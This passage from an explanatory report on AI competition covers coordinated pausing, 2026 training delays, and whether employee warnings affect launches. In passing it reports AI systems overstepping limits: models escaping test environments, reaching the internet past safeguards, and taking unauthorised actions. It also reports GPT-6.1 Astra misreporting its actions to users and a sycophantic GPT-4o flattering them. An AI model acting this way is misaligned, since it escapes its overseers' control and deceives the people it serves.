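| A launches now | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both companies would rather get 10 each by both waiting than 4 each by both launching. But whatever B does, A does better by launching. A gets 12 instead of 10 if B waits, and 4 instead of 2 if B launches. The same is true for B, so both launch. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

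The outcome changes if cautious customers and new recruits prefer the company that waited, and this is worth 3 points to A. A's result from delaying alone then rises from 2 to 5. If B launches, A now gets 5 by waiting and 4 by launching, so it waits. B's choices are the same as before, and it still launches, so A gets 5 and B gets 12.

One company's delay therefore helps in this version, since there is one rushed launch instead of two. But it doesn't persuade the rival to wait, and the rival makes more money than the careful company. For both to wait, somebody has to make rushing less attractive. A fine of 3 points for any untested launch would be enough, because a company could then get at most 9 by launching first, less than the 10 it gets when both wait.

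Companies also face this choice more than once. In the original game, suppose A and B agree to wait, and each will rush every later launch if the other ever cheats. A company that cheats gains 2 points now and loses 6 in every later round. If *p* is the chance of another round after each one, its expected future loss is 6*p*/(1 − *p*). That is at least 2 whenever *p* is 1/4 or more, so the agreement can hold even when the companies are quite unsure that there will be another round. However, each company must be able to see whether the other waited. The agreement also fails if one company believes the current round is the last, because it then expects no later loss from cheating.

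### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first appeared in 2013 and is about that last round. In its model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

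If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams can see each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake by cutting its safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected result is then about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore keep its safety level at Δ/*e*, or at full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster.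 Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.8.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about how capable each team is. A team that knows it is a close second can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front. Publishing who is ahead might therefore do harm, but the same reasoning does not apply to publishing how carefully each company tests its models.

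The model supports executives' claim that a company needs a lead before it can be careful, but it doesn't justify taking the lead and then continuing to develop AI as fast as possible. Its biggest assumption is that there is one race with one winner. So far, AI companies have released one model after another, which is closer to the repeated game. Someone who expects AI to start building its own successors soon may think the final round has already begun. Disagreement over this probably explains more of the dispute about delay than differences in how much people care about safety.

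### Pausing together

If no company wants to stop first, the companies could agree in advance on what would make them all stop. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed such a scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and withholds it from release. The other developers are told about the failure and pause work on similar models. The first developer then investigates the problem and adds protections. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

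The pause would also cover related publications and access to similar models already on the market, so the paper recommends that members of the scheme keep the weights of frontier models private. It also advises companies to allow for pauses in their research plans and to avoid promising release dates.

A pause could happen in four ways. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to do so. They could hire the same auditor, who would tell all of them when any model fails, or a law could require them to test and pause. In the two-company game, voluntary pausing leaves the payoffs much the same, while a legal duty with penalties works like the 3-point fine.

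Antitrust law is a serious obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party could avoid some of this problem. They leave open what counts as failing a test and which models are "similar", and a company under pressure would have strong reason to dispute both. One way to catch a company that skips its tests is a programme that lets employees report it to a trusted outsider.

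In an expert survey that the paper cites, 93% of 51 respondents agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though it is easier to agree with this than to define "sufficiently dangerous".

### Anthropic's pledge and Amodei's plan

Anthropic once promised to delay developing or releasing any model that could pose a catastrophic risk until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new rule, it holds back a dangerous model only while it believes it has "a significant lead" over its rivals, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which took the wording from Axios.

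The change follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions. There is also some merit in a company admitting that it would break a promise under pressure, since such a promise is worth little. But a model is no less dangerous because a rival has caught up, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead. An employee who wants a delay could once point to the promise, but now she may also have to win an argument about competitors.

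Anthropic then called, in June, for a mechanism that would let developers slow down together. Scientific American noted that some critics were unconvinced, and that the enormous computing facilities behind frontier AI would make a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce. The Next Web found it paradoxical that, within six months, Anthropic had weakened its pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for a slowdown and released the model anyway.

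In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had set. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. The first was the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to bring in regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. The evaluators matter to the other steps because, as in the repeated game, a company will keep waiting only if it can see that its rivals are waiting too.

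Amodei thinks some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government help. But laws take time, so he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Altman agreed with the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also backed it but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Governments did not support the call. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto concluded that the slowdown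 probably wouldn't happen.

### The delays of 2026 and the size of the leads

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median stay at the top of its capabilities index is about seven weeks. A six-week delay would use up most of that time. Amodei estimates that American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is roughly 12–23% of a lead of that length.

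These figures weaken the argument that a short delay would put China ahead. They also raise a problem for Amodei, who wrote that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By his own estimate, no American company has that long to spare. A slowdown that long would need Chinese cooperation or export controls that slow China by about as much.

| Delay in 2026 | Length | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
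| OpenAI stops some training of its latest models, August | Two weeks; longer for its largest planned run | Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own, after its own incidents |
| Anthropic stops training of some unreleased models, summer | Several weeks | OpenAI paused in the same period, then released Astra in September |
| OpenAI stops training and testing of its most capable models, September | No end date at the start | Google released Gemini 4 Neon by November; no matching pause is known |
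| Anthropic moves its next training run from November to January | At least six weeks | Too early to tell |

The first two pauses are weak evidence of one company matching another's delay, because both companies had found problems of their own at about the same time. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused after incidents that included Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions in a UK government test. Because the companies paused together, neither case shows what happens when one stops and the other carries on. OpenAI released Astra within a week of restarting its largest run, so the August pause does not seem to have hurt it much.

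In September OpenAI stopped again, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around then. OpenAI later called for common standards, partly because the decision to stop had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The disadvantage was probably real, though a company that wants its rivals to accept the same rules has reason to stress it.

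Rivals kept releasing models that autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Neon disproved critics' claims that the company had fallen out of the race, according to Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria, Nvidia, AMD & the Broader Market*. By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, according to thezvi in *AI #197*, but thezvi thought it had become less useful in many ways and still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's few weeks of caution appear to have set it back somewhat without putting it out of contention.

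Anthropic's latest delay is a better test, because no incident forced it. On 30 November the company said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work and has postponed some launches, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using that model to develop better ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

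In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and the benefits are so large. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Amodei also gives a reason why a company might gain by acting alone. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It resembles the extra 3 points for company A, except that rivals eventually copy A. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. A practice like publishing a safety report is also much easier to copy than a six-week delay.

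Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. One possible explanation is that training is so expensive that slower development could let the company earn more from the models it already has. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying use, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, though. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and investors also hoped Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 index, which would oblige some funds to buy its shares.

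OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, calling for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, with stronger safeguards before each new threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covered both announcements and described no matching delay by OpenAI. The two companies seem to agree that everyone should slow down, but of the two, only Anthropic has so far delayed its next training run.

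A six-week delay may also achieve less than it used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of development produces as much improvement as 12 weeks did in late 2025. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models while the new run is on hold.

### What would settle the question

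The simplest evidence of whether a delay helps would be rivals' schedules from before and after it. If Google or OpenAI heard of a delay at Anthropic and moved a training run from February to January, the delay made the race worse, whereas a move to March would mean it helped. Companies rarely publish such schedules, but embedded evaluators could see them and report whether runs moved earlier or later without giving dates.

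Somebody would also have to check whether the delay made the model safer. Anthropic could run the same security and alignment tests at the start of the delay and again in January, and publish both sets of results. It could say now what score would make it wait longer. If the results barely change, that will support the critics who called the delay a gesture, even if no rival gained from it.

The delays of 2026 did not test the competition argument severely, because they lasted only weeks and the companies that delayed were at or near the front of the field. No frontier developer is known to have waited six months since Anthropic held back the first Claude, when there was far less money in the market and the models were far less dangerous. If a company did so now, rivals' launches over the following year would be much better evidence about the competition argument than any executive's prediction.

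## Do internal warnings change release decisions?

The case for using a company's own channels depends on managers sometimes changing a release because an employee warned them. People who prefer to go outside the company think managers usually don't. The evidence consists of a few famous cases, some interview studies and one large statistical study of reporting systems.

A warning may lead a manager to postpone the launch, make it smaller, or go ahead with it but change the rules for the next one. Launches are also delayed for reasons unrelated to safety, so a delay that follows a warning may have had another cause.

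### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, when freezing temperatures were forecast. They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that stopped hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, because cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. They wanted to wait until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), the coldest at which a shuttle had flown.

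Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in a telephone conference with NASA, which was the proper channel. NASA's managers disputed the evidence, pointing out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, the managers withdrew the advice against launching, although the engineers who had given it still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

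Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that they'd had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The managers who heard the engineers' objection rejected it and did not pass it on, and the commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch never learned of it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damaged seals as normal because shuttles kept returning safely with them. She disputed the popular view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The engineers' charts that night were also weak by NASA's usual standards. If she is right, a worker can fail to stop a dangerous launch even when everyone in the meeting is honest and following the rules.

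Challenger is much better documented than any of the AI cases. The commission took testimony from people on both sides of the argument and published the documents.

### Bard and the first GPT-4o

Google released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed the company's AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. They put their view in a written risk assessment. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for such reviews, overruled it. Nearly 7,000 people saw an internal message from February in which another employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it.

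Gennai gave a different account. She said the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions in their document and added more risks to it. Senior leaders then made the decision. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

The reviewers did not stop Bard's launch, but they may have made it smaller. Bard opened with a waiting list in two countries and a notice that its answers could be wrong. Google has not published an earlier plan for a bigger launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers changed anything or Google had always meant to start small.

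The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date of 13 May 2024, despite complaints from employees, and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests said the company was rethinking its approach.

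Most of the staff who complained expected the model to pass, and it did. They objected that a rushed test might miss something. The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the model's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's published assessment rated that risk as medium, and the company's rules allowed release at that level. An extra week might therefore have made the report more accurate without changing the decision.

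### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

Experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some had said that this one "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the test results over its testers' impressions and launched the update.

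The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers, and the A/B test also used those ratings, so the update was likely to do well in it. OpenAI believes that training on the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

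The testers' warning was vague, though. They had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. A manager who hears only that a model feels "slightly off" can do little except ask for time to find the cause. A delay would have caused little disruption in this case, because OpenAI had not announced the update or a release date.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. The testers' warning thus influenced later launches, but only after the public had encountered the problem. OpenAI chose what to include in this account, but it had little reason to invent a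 warning it had ignored.

### Warnings about OpenAI's security

In November 2026, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Indian Express that OpenAI employees had been warning about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The employees took their concerns to top executives and the board, according to five unnamed people cited in the report. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

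One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain its models' weights. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed environments) where researchers test new models. Researchers often modified these tools, sometimes without anyone checking the changes. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

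In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate OpenAI. He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into the company's internal messages. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had fired him after he raised security with the board, which the company denied. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem that led to the break-in.

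Those warnings were mainly about spies and thieves, but DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes one that bore directly on a release date. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

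This is the clearest recent example of executives putting a schedule ahead of a specific warning. Times reporters saw the messages, so the account does not depend only on the workers' memories. However, the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes all such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. Better monitoring might have caught the agents earlier, but nobody has shown that it would have stopped them.

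OpenAI eventually acted. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers, who keep its systems running, to security work, one of Reuters' sources said. On 3 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced another security push with an outside firm and rewards of up to $172,000 for people who report serious flaws. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* reproduces the announcement. The timing suggests that the July attack and the press influenced the company more than years of complaints did, though the complaints may have helped by giving the engineers a list of things to fix.

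Staff can be slow to act even on an automated warning. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts applied to this one.

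### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's original report and did not name the tests. In testing, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe, and gave users a false account of its actions.

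Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a model that persists through obstacles may also exceed the limits a user has set. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reported this trade-off. The company planned to find out why the model had got worse and to keep refining it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

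Staff clearly had some part in the decision, because the safety team found the problems and its head explained them in public. The New York Times also attributed the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. But none of these accounts describes an employee persuading a manager who wanted to launch. They also don't give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or name the person who first proposed shelving the model. The researchers may have had to argue for the decision, or everyone may have agreed as soon as they saw the scores.

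GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch at OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when an employee is worried but the test results are good, as they were before the sycophantic update. The timing may also have mattered, because OpenAI had just paused some of its training after the 20 September incident and would have struggled to defend releasing a more deceptive model a few weeks later.

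### The cases compared

The table adds the Claude 3.7 Sonnet launch of February 2025, in which Anthropic's safety team got almost a week of extra tests.

| Case | Warning and who gave it | Channel | Decision | What followed | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol engineers: cold would stiffen the seals | Conference with NASA before launch | Launch | Seven deaths; no shuttle flights for 32 months | Testimony and documents from both sides |
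| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers: inaccurate and dangerous answers | Written risk assessment | Limited launch | Google said the debates were why it was limited | Employees, through the press; Google disputes parts |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety staff: too little time for tests | Internal complaints; exact route not public | Launch on the planned date | Model passed; team said it was rethinking the process | Employees, through the press; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
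| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Safety team: possible help with biological weapons | Directly to the chief executive | Almost a week of extra tests | Fears proved too strong; slightly late release | Bloomberg reporting |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers: behaviour felt slightly off | Hands-on testing | Launch | Withdrawn within days; new launch rules | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's security, 2022–2026 | Staff: secrets and tools poorly protected | Executives and board | Little change for years, according to staff | Security push from August 2026 | Five unnamed people, in The Indian Express; OpenAI defends its programme |
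| OpenAI's test monitoring, 2026 | Two employees: new models poorly monitored | Emails to top executives | Tests continued on schedule | Attack on Hugging Face | Two employees and messages seen by reporters, in DT Next |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety team: worse results on two evaluations | Internal safety tests | Release shelved | OpenAI kept refining the model | OpenAI's head of safety systems, in Rai and Mint |

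Warnings from safety teams led to the two clear delays, and in both cases the company could point to a specific danger. Anthropic's team also asked for only a few days of testing, which would show whether it was right. The Bard reviewers raised their concerns in an official role too, but this did not guarantee success, because Google's leaders were free to ignore their advice.

Eight cases are too few to support a general rule. Both delays also happened at companies that had publicly promised to test for dangers like these, and GPT-6.1 Astra came after a summer of embarrassing incidents.

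### What engineers and ethics staff report

Interview studies cover ordinary disputes that newspapers never report. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses from people who write software and interviewed 21 of them. They asked what ethical concerns the engineers had had about their work and how they had responded. Only one interviewee worked at a very large technology company at the time, so the study is more relevant to a bank adding a chatbot than to a frontier developer.

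Engineers were most successful when they raised faults that their employers also wanted to fix. One reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Crane accidents had recently been widely reported, and the company investigated and found a data entry mistake. Concerns about requested features were harder to resolve. An engineer working on flood insurance noticed that rounding a property's location could wrongly deny people cover, and he suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client told him to do the job as instructed, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

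A manager can also agree with a warning and still do nothing. Another engineer objected to an app that would track employees on their own phones, and proposed switching off the tracking when they left the work site. His boss accepted that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but said the fix was too much work.

One interviewee, who worked on hospital software, thought that rushing out an update would endanger patients. He refused to do the work and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management went back to consider whether the update was necessary, but the study does not report what they decided. Someone whose work was easier to replace might have got a different response.

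Some engineers had more success by appealing to the company's interests. A machine-learning researcher who worried that a system for identifying faces could support surveillance told his managers that the team lacked the staff to build it. He persuaded them to try something easier, checking whether two pictures showed the same person. A manager who accepts this kind of argument may not realise there was an ethical concern, so her records would not show that a warning had worked.

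Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied people whose job was to raise such concerns. Of their 25 interviews, 21 were with people in responsible AI or related roles. These workers found their colleagues mostly friendly, but product managers resisted advice that would delay a launch. One worker, Sam (names are pseudonyms), said that nobody was hostile to her suggestions but that there was "this pressure to get this thing out". Another, Morgan, said that when the team got in the way of someone else's launch, sometimes no vice-president would back the team.

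The timing of the advice made a large difference. People reported good experiences when a team consulted them while still designing a product. But teams often came to them after training the model and shortly before launch, when there was little time to change anything.

Ethics staff also struggled to provide the evidence that managers wanted. One interviewee had interned at a company that made money by keeping people on its platform. His job was to find proof that doing nothing about harmful content would cost the company more than slowing its spread. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Like the Challenger engineers, he had to prove the danger before anyone would act. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

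Some people did better when they avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product, which fits Widder and colleagues' finding about the crane. This approach is of limited use when the safer product is also slower or less popular. For example, an honest chatbot may be less popular than a flattering one.

Workers may never voice many of their worries. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), researchers in Oslo found that more than half of 421 software developers had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company. Regret can come years after a launch, so this doesn't mean half of them saw a problem in time to object.

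None of these studies can establish how often warnings succeed. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had a concern to describe, and they warn against using their results to estimate how common anything is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Both studies present the worker's side of the dispute but not the manager's.

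### Internal reports and lawsuits

The largest body of evidence comes from hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed the nearly two million reports that AIWI cites in its campaign, using data from a company that supplies reporting systems to other firms. They looked at how many reports each firm received, how detailed the reports were, how closely managers reviewed them, and how long the reviews took, then compared the use of the systems with the firms' legal troubles.

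Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* found that firms whose use of their internal whistleblowing systems was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between firms) had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch argue that a firm with many reports does not necessarily have more problems. They compare such a firm to a family in which a teenager brings problems to the dinner table, where the parents can help. On this view, a firm with few reports may have staff who keep quiet.

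The comparison is sensible, but the study shows only an association. Nobody randomly assigned firms busy or quiet hotlines, so good management could explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Ethical Systems notes that older and more profitable firms used their systems more. Researchers can adjust for age and profit, but it is much harder to measure how decent a firm's managers are.

Even if the reports did prevent lawsuits, they were about problems such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. A manager usually wants to stop theft from the company, but may resist a warning that a model needs three more weeks of tests if she promised the launch date herself.

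### Warnings that leave no trace

People rarely hear about warnings that worked. If an engineer reports a fault and her manager postpones the launch, there is no accident to investigate and no angry employee to call a journalist. The engineer may not even think of her report as a warning.

Suppose employees at a company give 100 warnings in a year, and managers act on 60 of them. Ten of the 40 rejected warnings become public after an accident or a leak, as do two of the 60 accepted ones. Outsiders hear about only these 12 warnings, 83% of which were rejected, and conclude that managers rarely act on warnings, even though they acted on 60% of them.

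A company can also seem to listen to warnings more often than it does. If managers accept ten warnings out of 100 and announce all ten, and five of the 90 they reject leak out, outsiders will think the company listens two-thirds of the time. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision to a newspaper. The emails about monitoring became public because reporters obtained them.

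Famous cases also make warnings look more accurate than they are. If executives had ignored the two employees' emails and nothing had gone wrong, the New York Times would have had much less reason to write about them. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet case is unusual because the public learned of a warning that turned out to be mostly mistaken.

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch faced a similar problem. Among earlier flights with damaged seals, temperature seemed to make little difference, since damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged seals, while every colder launch did. Judging whether warnings work likewise requires looking at launches where nothing went wrong.

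Few people remember that NASA had already postponed Challenger's flight several times, most recently on 27 January because of a jammed hatch fitting and then strong winds.

### What records would settle it

A company could answer much of the question by keeping a list of safety concerns that staff raise before each release. Staff would have to write each entry before the decision, while nobody knew the outcome, and include the planned release date, the fault they expected and the change they wanted. The person responsible would then add the decision and the reasons, and someone would check six months later whether the fault had appeared.

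The list would also need to include every release that nobody objected to, because software is often late anyway. If 30% of launches with a warning and 28% of launches without one slipped by two weeks or more, the warnings would appear to have had little effect. Even a larger gap might not be due to the warnings, since workers are more likely to object to a product with serious faults, which might have been late even if nobody had objected. The written reasons would help to distinguish delays caused by warnings from delays caused by the faults themselves.

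Counting reports, as AIWI asks companies to do at Level 2, would be useful but would not show whether the reports changed release decisions. A company might receive 200 concerns, answer all of them and still release everything on time. Outsiders would also need to know how many concerns led to a delay, a narrower release or a fix, and how many of the rejected concerns proved right.

Managers might keep awkward concerns off the list, particularly if the company planned to publish the totals. An embedded evaluator could check by confidentially asking a random sample of staff whether they had raised anything that was missing. No such study is under way at OpenAI, and the closest thing is Transluce's second assessment, due in early 2027. Transluce could find out who proposed shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and whether anyone senior wanted to launch it, but the assessment is about tests, so it may miss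 an objection that an employee raised without a test result.

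## Has collective pressure slowed or stopped anything?

Employees acting together have stopped a few projects at technology companies. Google gave up a military contract and a search engine for China after staff objected, and OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated in five days. But no frontier developer is known to have postponed a model because of a petition, a strike or a union demand.

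It is usually hard to tell how much credit the workers deserve, because journalists, politicians or investors were often pressing the company at the same time and executives rarely say who influenced them.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone video with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018, employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people eventually signed, nearly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned.

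On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Executives seldom give such direct evidence that a protest mattered, though this backlash came from outside academics as well as employees. A week later, Google published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

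The employees got less than they asked for. Google finished the work it had promised and said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Giving up Maven was also fairly cheap. Google told staff the contract was worth $9 million, although internal emails obtained by The Intercept suggested that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

Other contractors carried on with Maven, and the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website. The protest therefore kept Google out of Maven for some years but did not stop the project.

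A much smaller protest at Google may be a more useful example for someone who wants a delay. In early 2018, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps sensitive data on physically separate machines and that Google needed to compete for some secret government work. Bloomberg reported that a senior executive then postponed the feature, though one of its unnamed sources remembered it being scaled back. The engineers didn't need a petition because they were the people who would have built the feature.

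### Dragonfly

In 2018, Google staff objected to Dragonfly, a secret project to build a search app for China that would block results the government banned. Of that year's cases, it is the most like a dispute about a release, because Google had not yet launched the app.

Many employees first heard of Google's Dragonfly project on 1 August 2018, when The Intercept revealed the plan. About 1,400 of them signed a letter that month asking for more openness and a say in ethical reviews. In November a second group published an open letter telling Google to cancel the project, and more than 700 people signed it. No more than 2% of staff signed either letter. Several employees resigned, while hundreds of others signed a letter in favour of Dragonfly, according to TechCrunch.

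Google's head of search had told the team that he hoped to launch within six to nine months. The launch never happened, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

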